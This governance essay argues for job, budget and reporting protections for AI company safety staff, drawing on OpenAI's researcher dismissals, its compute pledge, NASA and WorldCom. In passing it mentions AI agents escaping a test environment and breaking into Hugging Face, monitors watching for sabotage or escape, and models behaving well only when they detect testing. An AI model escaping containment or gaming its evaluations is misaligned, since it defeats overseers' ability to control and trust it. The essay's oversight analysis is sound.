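A private company would find it hard to create this kind of job protection by contract alone. American courts seldom force a company to keep an executive it wants to remove, and usually award money instead. For-cause protection at an AI company would therefore mostly make dismissal more expensive, and a company that expects to earn billions from a release can afford that. A statute could provide for reinstatement, as some American whistleblower laws do.

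### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Two had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

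The three replied the following week with a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote that they had followed the company's working norms as these then stood, and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Each described a different case:

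- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation that OpenAI had let in to study the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, which means keeping their reasoning readable enough for people to check. He said he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. In his exit call, he wrote, the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
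- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she asked the IT department to remove it, that the department failed to do so, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

They denied leaking a story to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had also heard rumours about a memo shared at board level, but nobody at the company had put that allegation to them. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to give outside safety auditors a place inside the company, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

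OpenAI rejected this account. It said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which gives both versions, reports the company's claim that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

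Outsiders can't tell who is right here, just as they can't with the dismissals of Devin Kim at xAI and Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI. The researchers did not respond to NPR's requests for interviews. OpenAI has given no details, perhaps out of ordinary discretion about personnel matters or because its case is weak. Colleagues can't see the evidence either, so whoever is right, a cautious person will assume that talking to METR is now dangerous.

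None of the three researchers was the safety head, and a rule that sent every researcher's dismissal to the board would be unworkable at a company of OpenAI's size. A lighter rule might work, requiring management to give anyone in the safety function written reasons before dismissing them and to send a copy, with the person's reply, to the board's safety committee. The three researchers' letter reached that committee after they had lost their jobs.

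### Telling pretext from misconduct

Safety employees sometimes break rules, and a safety head knows many of a company's most dangerous secrets, so the company must be able to act quickly against one who leaks or steals. But leaking, the most common accusation, can be hard to distinguish from normal safety research, because researchers regularly talk to outside experts and a small change in what they share can make it a leak. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported. Aschenbrenner worked on safety, and Izmailov had spent time on the same team. By Aschenbrenner's account, retold in *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, the main charge concerned a planning memo that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts.

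A company can narrow this overlap beforehand by writing down which information safety staff may share, with whom and after whose approval. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". If that is correct, a reviewer would have trouble deciding whether Korbak broke them. OpenAI maintains that its policies were clear, and if so, it could show the committee their text and date.

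In a dispute over a dismissal, the reviewer can consider whether the rule existed before the conduct, whether the company has dismissed product engineers for the same thing, whether the investigation started before or after the unwelcome finding, and who ordered it. None of these settles the matter alone. An executive who is angry about a blocked launch may look for misconduct and find some, so a dismissal can be retaliatory even when the offence is real. The most useful question is then whether the company would have dismissed an employee who had done the same thing but had never delayed anything. Management should have to show that it would have, since it has the records.

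Somebody with access could easily check much of this evidence. Server logs would show when Wang opened the message and whether she had asked to lose access to the inbox. Balesni's messages to his managers would show whether they knew what he was sharing. An outside lawyer bound to secrecy could probably read the relevant material within a couple of weeks, without the company making anything public.

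*Cook* offers a usable standard for how serious an offence must be to justify removal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority wanted a "substantial threshold" that takes account of the gravity of the alleged misconduct and its connection with the officer's duties. Selling model weights, the files that make up a trained model, would easily meet that threshold, while a late expense claim would not. Cases in between, such as a careless email to an evaluator, will be disputed. A rule that tried to list every offence would either miss some or become so broad that it protected nobody.

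During the inquiry, the company could suspend the safety head's access to secrets but keep paying them. This addresses the risk of a leak, but it also removes an opponent during a launch, whatever the inquiry later finds. To guard against this, the board can name a deputy in advance who takes over all the safety head's powers on the same day, including any power to pause a release. Management then gains very little by suspending the safety head, unless the deputy is easier to influence.

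### Removal by reorganisation

A company can also abolish a safety office without dismissing its staff. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and had made senior people in existing teams responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), no single team saw all the risks together any longer.

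OpenAI disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web admitted that it should have sought comment before publishing, and the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. CTech quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, giving "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" as a reason for the change, one that supporters of embedded safety would recognise.

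Both sides describe specialists who are responsible for separate dangers, but they disagree about whether a team still exists, which depends partly on what one means by a team. The change may have been smaller than it sounded. OpenAI had replaced the first head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024 without announcing it. When his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in 2025, a spokesperson already described the work as spread over several teams. The new arrangement could be stronger than the old one if all the specialists now report to one head of safety who can see every result and go to the board, but it is weaker if each of them depends on a product or research manager for pay and promotion.

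Ordinary removal rules would not have prevented this. Apparently no one was dismissed, so the board had no dismissal to approve and no one had to prove cause. A fixed term protects the holder of a post only while the post exists. The German rule in the Leistritz case protects people from losing their jobs, but no one has reported that OpenAI threatened any jobs.

To cover reorganisation, a rule would have to protect the work itself. The company could list the tasks of its safety function, such as testing for biological and cyber dangers and judging the safeguards, and require board approval before anyone moves a task, changes who sets the testers' pay or leaves the safety head's post vacant for more than, say, 60 days. Managers would object, with some justification, that research changes quickly and that they can't go to the board each time they move five people. A threshold would help by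 letting them move a few testers to another project for a month without approval, while still requiring it to move a fifth of the testers permanently.

### Terms and reappointment

A fixed term gives a safety head some years before anyone has to decide whether to keep them. If the term is renewable, the safety head will start thinking about that decision well before it is made.

Suppose a safety head earns $1 million a year more than they could elsewhere, and believes they have an 80% chance of a second four-year term, but only a 30% chance if they hold up the next big release. Holding it up would then cost them $2 million in expected pay, half of the extra $4 million they would earn over a second term. In the first year of the term, they might hope that by renewal time the board will have forgotten the quarrel or the danger will have proved real, but they can't count on either in the last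 year.

Approving a release is the safe choice for a safety head whose reappointment depends on executives with a launch date. Research on elected judges suggests that this worry is realistic. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) found that trial judges in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their next election approached, which carried little risk because voters rarely complain that sentences are too long. The comparison is loose, since judges face a public vote and a safety head would face a few people who know them well.

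One remedy is to take the renewal decision away from the people who lose out when the safety head orders a hold. If outside directors make the decision a full year before the term ends, a hold during that last year can't affect it. The more thorough remedy is a single long term. A Federal Reserve governor can't be reappointed after serving a full 14-year term, and neither can the head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, after a 15-year term. Terms that long would be unwise at an AI company, where an expert's knowledge may be out of date within a few years and good candidates may not want to commit for so long. Five or six years seems more suitable, though nobody has tested any length in this industry.

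A safety head limited to a single term can't hope for reappointment but still has to think about their next job. Few employers need an expert in catastrophic AI risk, and most of those that pay well are AI companies, where executives may prefer someone without a reputation for stopping launches. If the company guarantees a year's pay after the term ends, the safety head can wait to look for work until they have stopped judging releases.

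## Protected budgets and computing power

Executives can keep a safety head in the job and still stop the work by giving the testers too few people or too little time on the company's machines. They rarely have to admit doing this, because they can point to a big customer that needs the same chips or a 10% cut to every team, and no court would call that retaliation. A team that runs fewer tests also finds fewer problems, so it then seems to have needed less money. Rules on dismissal don't prevent this, so a safety function also needs a protected budget.

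### Why computing power matters as much as money

In most industries, an inspector with enough money can buy whatever an inspection requires. AI safety staff also need computing power ("compute"), which means time on the specialised chips (GPUs) that train and run models. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes AI research as largely an experimental science in which better methods tend to follow access to compute. This applies to safety research too, where one way to test a method for detecting dangerous models is to train a misbehaving model on purpose and see whether the method detects it.

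Cash is a poor substitute for a share of the company's own computing power. A well-funded safety team could rent chips from a cloud provider, but no company would happily let it copy an unreleased model to an outside data centre. The team therefore has to use the company's machines and wait in the same queue as the people building the product. Its place in the queue can matter as much as its total allowance, because tests run the week after a launch can't inform the decision to launch.

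### Who can take the money back

Companies can protect a budget in several ways, which differ mainly in who can undo them.

| Form | Who can reverse it | How it can fail without anyone reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise by executives | The same executives | They put it off, or dispute what it meant |
| Budget line approved by the board | The board | Management releases the money late or leaves posts unfilled |
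| Fixed percentage | Whoever can amend the rule: management for a policy, the board and shareholders for a charter, legislators for a statute | Management reclassifies other work as safety |
| Assets held by a separate legal entity | Nobody at the company, for assets already handed over | The company stops contributing, or picks pliable trustees |

Meta has promised in writing that its Director of Alignment and Risk will have enough computing power, but AI companies have not reliably kept their promises. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Caputo's separate fund for safety teams would come closest to the last row of the table, if a separate body held it.

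### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known promise of safety resources came on July 5, 2023, when OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI set itself four years to solve the problem and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over that period.

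OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team less than a year later. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request extra "flex" capacity between resets. According to these sources, managers routinely refused the team's requests. One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the fourth year.

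Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment, but Leike made the central complaint publicly, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said that access got worse after Sutskever joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said the trouble went back to the team's first days. Several described Sutskever as the only member with enough standing to win arguments over chips. If they were right, the budget depended on one person's favour with management, which a ring fence is meant to prevent.

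Five US senators asked OpenAI that July whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had promised at least 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, over several years, and had always meant this for safety work across the company. Altman repeated the commitment on August 1, in a post that NDTV reproduced, but he wrote only of "the computing resources" and left out the 2023 limit, so a casual reader would think he meant a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

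The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's position, since the company said it expected many teams to contribute. But the stated purpose was to control superintelligent systems, which OpenAI described as work in addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe. Counting that product work towards the 20% would change the promise. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still argue that it has time to comply, but it has not published a running total that would let anyone check.

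Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm rather than keep them "cloistered". This could have helped them, since a safety researcher on a large, favoured team may get more chips than one who leads a small, unpopular team. But it also makes the share of resources that goes to safety nearly impossible to measure, because the same experiment may serve both safety and other research.

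### Why the base matters

The size of a 20 percent allocation depends on the total it is measured against, and AI companies' computing power grows very quickly.

As an illustration, with invented growth rates, suppose the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 equals the amount it used in the first year of the pledge. Call this amount *C*. If yearly use then triples, the four-year total is

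*C* + 3*C* + 9*C* + 27*C* = 40*C*.

The pledge is a fifth of *C*, or 0.2*C*, which is 0.5% of everything the company used (0.2 ÷ 40). The other interpretations give very different results.

| What the 20% applies to | Safety compute over four years | Share of the 40*C* total |
|---|---|---|
| The secured amount, once | 0.2*C* | 0.5% |
| The secured amount, again in each of the four years | 0.8*C* | 2% |
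| Whatever the company uses each year | 8*C* | 20% |

The most generous reading gives safety 40 times as much compute as the least generous, mostly because the company's compute grows. If the company spread the 0.2*C* evenly, safety would get 5% of its compute in the first year and less than 0.2% in the fourth, when its models would be most powerful. With no growth, the one-off version would come to 5% of the total, and with yearly doubling to 1.3%.

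OpenAI might object that "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received. If it had already contracted for half of the 40*C*, the pledge would amount to 10% of the total. OpenAI did not disclose how much it had contracted for. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since used the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres to estimate that they hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. A fifth of that would be equivalent to 340,000 H100s.

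A company that wants outsiders to believe such a pledge could state in a few lines the base, the unit, the period, which projects count, and who does the counting.

### Proposals for a fixed share

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues made the most prominent call for a spending target. They asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They noted that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Because the target is a share of the current budget, the amount would grow with the company. They did not calculate the one-third figure, and it is better understood as a demand that safety rank alongside making models more capable.

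The obvious way to cheat is to relabel existing work as safety work. Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters prefer. Pachocki counts this technique as progress in alignment and also as key to building the early AI assistants. An accountant could defend booking its whole cost under either safety or product development. A company could probably reach a third this way without running any additional experiments.

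A budget set as a percentage can also be spent in a rush, cut, or spent on domestic costs, as happened with Britain's foreign aid. Parliament wrote a target of 0.7% of national income into law in 2015. That year the National Audit Office reported that the aid department had rushed to find extra spending late in 2013 to hit the target for the calendar year. In 2021 the government cut the target to 0.5% without repealing the law, because the law only required ministers to explain a miss to Parliament. By 2022 more than a quarter of the aid budget was paying for refugees inside Britain, which international rules allow.

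A spending target also measures effort rather than results. Some safety research leads nowhere, and a company could spend a third of its budget on good safety research and then ignore the findings. Some teams also can't make good use of a sudden increase in resources. Twenty-five researchers, for example, may not have enough good experiments ready to use a fifth of a large company's chips.

These objections count against treating the share as proof of safety, but they don't show that a budget floor is useless. They do suggest separating research on controlling future systems from the safety head's own testing, which the public argument tends to treat together. The research is open-ended, and its proper size is a matter of judgment. The testing needs a more definite amount of resources, which depends on how many models the company plans to release and how long a thorough test takes. A company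 could spend heavily on research and still leave the safety head without chips ten days before a launch. For testing, a guaranteed minimum of computing power with first place in the queue seems more useful than a percentage.

### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to "AI resilience", its term for protecting society against the risks of AI. It did not say how it would divide the money between the two, and none of it was for the company's own safety staff.

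In August 2026, OpenAI gave another 20% figure, this time for monitoring. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the automated systems that watch its models during training and testing for signs of theft, sabotage or escape. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), these systems use compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute they monitor, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting it. If the monitored work took up a quarter of a company's compute, to use a hypothetical figure, monitoring would add 5% to the total. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. The monitoring is probably worthwhile, but it guards current models and does nothing to fulfil the 2023 pledge. OpenAI gave no figure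 for alignment research in the same announcement.

OpenAI said it would move safety and alignment work into its newly secured computing environments first, which gives that work priority for a while. On August 7 it restricted its Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Stopping a dangerous project therefore doesn't give safety staff more compute unless a rule assigns them some of the freed capacity.

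Outsiders can't work out safety's share of spending or compute at other companies either. Epoch AI put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion. It divides AI companies' costs into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no line for safety. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on 37 indicators, including the technical safety research they do, but none for safety's share. Publishing the figure and its definition each year would be an easy improvement. Even if the definition were debatable, people could see whether the share was falling.

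### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

Two NASA shuttle accidents showed the danger of having a program pay for its own safety checks. After the first, the Challenger accident, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters, but the office mostly wrote policy and gave advice. On January 16, 2003, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the left wing, leaving a hole. Hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle returned on February 1, and all seven people on board died.

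The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in August 2003 that the shuttle's safety organisation depended on the shuttle program for its resources and could not carry out detailed analyses of its own. Safety staff could approve the program's engineering work or argue against it in meetings, where the program nearly always had more information and more analysts. During Columbia's flight, safety staff attended the meetings but mostly stayed quiet while managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damaged wing. An AI safety team without enough compute is in much the same position, since it can only comment on tests that the product team has chosen and run.

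The program's managers also decided what counted as a problem. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another shuttle. Managers declined to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have pressured them to resolve it before flying again. They were trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for a section of the space station, and NASA had handed out a screensaver counting down to it.

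The investigators recommended that an independent technical authority be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. It would take over from the shuttle program the sole power to grant waivers, decide which events were anomalies, and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

In late 2004, NASA's chief engineer at headquarters began issuing warrants to senior engineers, who could then set requirements and rule on exceptions in their specialties without relying on the shuttle program for their pay. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, the agency soon moved this authority into the engineering organizations of its regional centers. Later rules set up parallel lines of authority for safety and for crew health, and kept the principle that the programs under review should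 not fund the reviewers. Moving the authority to the centers brought it closer to people with current knowledge of the hardware, but also to center directors, who want programs to succeed because programs bring work to their centers.

A test came in June 2006, when Bryan O'Connor, NASA's chief safety officer, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some foam on its tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He accepted a risk to the vehicle but thought the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, which is why O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. The safe return doesn't prove Griffin right, but the process was better than the one before Challenger because the objection reached the person with the power to decide, and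 he gave reasons for rejecting it.

The shuttle's 22 flights after Columbia without the loss of a crew are weak evidence for the new structure. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely. NASA had also altered the tank and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit.

### Money that management cannot reach

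NASA's headquarters could move its reviewers' budget at any time. Most owners of American nuclear reactors, by contrast, put money into a trust that their managers can't take back. The money is for dismantling the reactor and cleaning up the site, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more and happens when the plant no longer earns anything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires owners to guarantee the money in advance. If they use a trust, its rules require the trust to be separate from the company's assets and "outside the administrative control" of the company.

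Detailed rules do much to protect decommissioning funds. The NRC sets a minimum amount by formula, and owners report on their funds at least every two years. Before the plant closes, an owner can spend only 3% of the formula amount, and only on planning. If the owner is not a regulated utility, the trust can't invest in the owner's shares or bonds, and the trustee must give the NRC advance notice and a chance to object to most payments made before decommissioning begins.

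Britain took a looser approach in the early 1990s. The public widely understood a levy on electricity bills to be for the state nuclear company's old reactors, but the company held the money with its general funds and used part of it to build a new reactor, Sizewell B.

Trusts can fail too. Falling markets left some American funds short after 2008, and the NRC had to ask owners how they would make up the difference. The ordinary rules barred the owner of the closed Vermont Yankee plant from using trust money to manage spent fuel, but the owner asked the NRC for an exemption and got one in 2015, despite the state's objections.

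An AI company could copy the basic structure by paying in advance for a block of computing time and giving a trust the right to allocate it. The safety head would request computing time from the trustees, and unused time would carry over to the next quarter rather than return to the product teams. The machines would have to be in the company's own secure data centres, where the models are, so executives could still physically obstruct access. A contract could make them pay the trust for every hour it lost.

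The ban on owning the sponsor's shares would also be worth copying. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so its ability to pay for work on AI risks rises and falls with the company's commercial success. A safety trust with the same kind of portfolio would lose money whenever the safety head delayed an important release.

The comparison is weakest on how much to set aside. Engineers can estimate what it costs to dismantle a reactor, and the job eventually ends, but nobody can estimate the cost of controlling future AI systems in the same way, and chips bought today will be outdated within a few years. A trust therefore suits the more predictable part of the work, such as a year or two of testing and the testers' salaries. That would be enough to keep a safety team running through a dispute with management.

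## Internal audit: two reporting lines and private board sessions

A safety team with secure jobs and its own budget can still fail if its findings reach the directors only through the chief executive. Internal auditors have long faced this problem. They check whether a company's controls work, in areas from accounting to computer security, and sometimes have to tell the directors that the executives' reports are wrong. The profession usually handles this through dual reporting, in which auditors answer to the board on the substance of their work and to the chief executive on day-to-day administration.

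### How the two lines work

The profession's main rulebook is the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect in January 2025. It divides power over the head of internal audit, or chief audit executive, like this:

| Matter | The board | Senior management |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, which sets the auditors' authority and scope | Approves it | Comments on it |
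| Audit plan and budget | Approves them | Handles the administration |
| Appointment and removal | Authorises them | Gives its views |
| Pay and performance review | Gives its views | Runs the process |
| Access to records and staff | Asks whether anyone is restricting it | Helps to provide it |

In a typical year, the audit head identifies the company's main risks and proposes a plan of audits to the board. After the board approves the plan, the auditors carry it out and report the results to both the board and senior management. If managers dispute a finding, the audit head normally talks to them first, so the board hears their side accurately. If the dispute could keep the auditors from doing their job, the audit head must give the board the facts, and the board considers whether to step in. At least once a year, the audit head must tell the board whether the audit function is still independent.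 Late documents, pressure to change a finding and a budget too small for the work count as possible threats to independence.

The administrative line exists partly because part-time directors can't approve holidays and expenses. The Institute of Internal Auditors also thinks a senior boss gives auditors the standing to challenge other managers, and it recommends that this boss be the chief executive. Reporting to the chief financial officer is riskier because the auditors may have to examine departments their own boss runs.

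Pay is the weak point in this design. A chief executive who can't dismiss the audit head without the board's agreement can still penalize them with a small bonus. An AI company that copied the model would do better to let outside directors set the safety head's pay.

The standards also allow the audit head to agree with the board and management that one of these conditions is unnecessary, provided they document their reasons and what will compensate for its absence. An audit head who disagrees can only record that the condition was refused and show that record to the outside assessor who reviews the quality of the department's work.

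### What a private session adds

The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends that the audit head meet the directors without executives present at least once a year, and considers quarterly private sessions better practice.

Some companies must hold these meetings. NYSE (2026), the current governance rules for companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, requires each company to have an internal audit function within a year of listing. The company can hire an outside firm to do this work, but not the firm that audits its accounts. The board's audit committee, which must have at least three directors, all independent of management, must meet "separately, periodically" with managers, internal auditors and outside auditors, though the rules don't specify how often. The exchange reasons that separate meetings may bring out problems that joint ones don't.

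Executives often see a draft of a written report and argue over the wording. Auditors also know that a report may turn up in a lawsuit, so they write carefully. In a private session, a director can ask how sure the auditor is, what the report left out and whether anyone has made the work difficult. The auditor can mention that one department has twice been slow to hand over records, which is too minor for a report but may be the first sign of something serious.

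Private board sessions work best when they are routine. If an audit head sees the directors alone only when something is wrong, asking for a meeting is close to making an accusation, and the executives will notice. A meeting held every quarter gives them no reason for suspicion. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors, the audit head should normally tell senior management about these discussions, but not when the subject is, for example, a senior manager's own misconduct.

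A director can forget or deny a private conversation much more easily than a dated memo, so a safety head with a serious finding should put it in a memo as well as discuss it.

### WorldCom in 2002

After the American telecommunications company WorldCom collapsed, three new directors investigated for its board. Their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) found that the internal audit department had reported "in most respects" to Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, who was directing an accounting fraud.

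The largest part of the fraud involved line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other companies to carry calls over their networks. These were its biggest expense, and a company has to subtract such expenses from its profit straight away. From 2001, Sullivan's accountants instead recorded billions of dollars of line costs as though WorldCom had bought long-lasting equipment, which moved the expense into later years and made current profits look higher.

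Until 2002, internal audit mostly reviewed operations and generally didn't examine financial reporting. Managers strongly influenced which operations it reviewed. Beresford and colleagues found no sign that any employee, even those who suspected the fraud, had raised an accounting concern with internal audit before April 2002. Some believed, or had read on the company's website, that the department reported directly to Sullivan, and one thought that approaching it would put their job at risk.

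That spring Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, had her team review WorldCom's spending on equipment. On May 29 the auditors first heard about "prepaid capacity", a label for adjustments of about $800 million a quarter. The manager who mentioned it said he didn't understand it. David Myers, the company's controller, emailed Cooper to suggest that there was little to audit, and Sullivan asked her to wait until the third quarter, but she ignored them. Gene Morse, a manager on her team, got into the computerised accounting records and quickly found the enormous, round-number entries. On June 17 Cooper and a colleague went from office to office asking for the documents behind the entries, until Myers admitted that he had none.

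By then Cooper had already bypassed Sullivan. Early in the audit she took the entries to Max Bobbitt, a member of the board's audit committee, and to KPMG, WorldCom's new outside auditor. She told Bobbitt that Sullivan was resisting the audit. Bobbitt and KPMG encouraged her to continue but wanted more evidence before involving the full committee. On June 20 Sullivan asked Bobbitt to hold off for the rest of the week. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that day.

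Even then, Sullivan's explanation seemed reasonable to some of the people at the meeting who weren't accountants, and some thought KPMG didn't understand the industry. But KPMG held its position, and on June 24 WorldCom's former auditor, Arthur Andersen, withdrew its approval of the 2001 accounts. WorldCom fired Sullivan and announced on June 25 that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion out of expenses. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later and went on to disclose another $3.831 billion in misreported earnings. Beresford and colleagues put the total of false or unsupported entries at more than $9 billion.

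The fraud had lasted about three years, but the internal auditors and the committee exposed it within four weeks of hearing the term "prepaid capacity". Cooper needed to be able to tell someone who didn't take orders from Sullivan, and Bobbitt's refusal to wait was just as important. Access to the records also mattered, since WorldCom's staff had repeatedly refused to give Andersen access to the same computerised ledger.

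The timing was also unusually good. Regulators had sent WorldCom an inquiry letter in March, chief executive Bernard Ebbers had resigned in April, and KPMG had just replaced Andersen. Cooper might have failed a year earlier, when the audit committee was meeting for as little as three to five hours a year, which would have left little time for private sessions.

The New York Stock Exchange tightened its rules after the scandal, and American regulators approved the new version on November 4, 2003 (NYSE, 2003).

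### When reporting to directors makes auditors more cautious

These rules assume that auditors will speak more freely to directors than to managers. Norman, Rose and Rose tested that assumption in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (2010), using an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors and a supplementary survey. They varied the level of fraud risk and compared assessments meant for an audit committee with those meant for management. Auditors felt more personally threatened when reporting a high risk to the committee, and they gave the committee lower risk ratings than they gave management.

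A likely explanation is that a high rating embarrasses managers in front of the board, and those managers still influence the auditor's pay. The auditor also can't easily take the rating back. A high rating that goes only to management is a private warning, which lets managers fix the problem quietly. Norman and colleagues see the committee itself as a possible threat to auditors' independence. They also found that having auditors assess a fraud risk in parts instead of as a whole did not bring the expected benefits.

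The experiment suggests that access to the board can make a safety head more timid if executives still control that person's career. It doesn't justify reporting only to management, which at WorldCom would have meant reporting the fraud to Sullivan, who was responsible for it. This is also only one experiment, and the participants' real jobs didn't depend on their answers. Nor does it show which ratings were more accurate, since auditors may exaggerate to get a manager's attention.

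An AI company could reduce the pressure by not letting its safety head choose who sees a risk rating. The safety head would rate each risk once, using criteria fixed before testing began, and the directors and executives would receive the rating at the same time. Sending it to the board would then be routine, and nobody could treat it as disloyal.

### Schuett's case for auditing AI companies

Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the companies building the most capable models should adopt internal audit from other industries. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the company's risks.

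He thinks auditors could find weak safety practices, give directors more accurate information and offer employees a safe way to report misconduct.

A company testing a model for dangerous abilities may never run an important test, or may run one that poorly reflects how people will use the model. The researchers who built the model may play down a worrying result, and a sufficiently capable model might behave well only because it can tell that it is being tested. Internal auditors could examine how the company chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check whether staff were serving the purpose of the company's safety framework or meeting only its formal requirements.

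Schuett illustrates the second benefit with OpenAI's board, whose members reportedly believed in 2023 that Sam Altman had withheld important information from them. He admits it is hard to say whether an audit function would have changed anything.

For the third, he imagines an engineer who thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and whose boss threatens to fire them for saying so. An internal auditor could take the case to the board without secrets leaving the company. As WorldCom shows, this only works if employees know that the auditors exist and believe that they don't answer to the person under suspicion.

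Schuett sets out three limits as well:

- **Friction.** OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. Auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, he thinks, and fixing them could have added weeks or months.
- **Capture.** Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors whatever the organisation chart says, so companies also need outside checks.
- **Dependence on individuals.** Few people know both auditing and AI, and an auditor who lacks the ability or the will to find problems is of little use.

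He doesn't think these outweigh the benefits. He cites research linking internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but most of it shows only an association. Well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors.

### What the auditors would examine

Schuett left open how such a department would work from day to day. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, partly to show how companies could meet the EU code's requirement to assign someone to provide assurance. They divided the work into three kinds of audit.

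| Audit | What it examines | How soon the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and filters withstand attack | Quickly | High |
| System | Whether security, monitoring and incident response work in practice | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people make release decisions with the right information | Slowest | Low |

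Governance audits are the cheapest, so a company may be tempted to stop there. Gomez and colleagues warn against this, citing Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Equifax had written policies for handling security risks but failed to fix known weaknesses, which attackers exploited in 2017. An auditor who read only the policies could have given the company a good mark.

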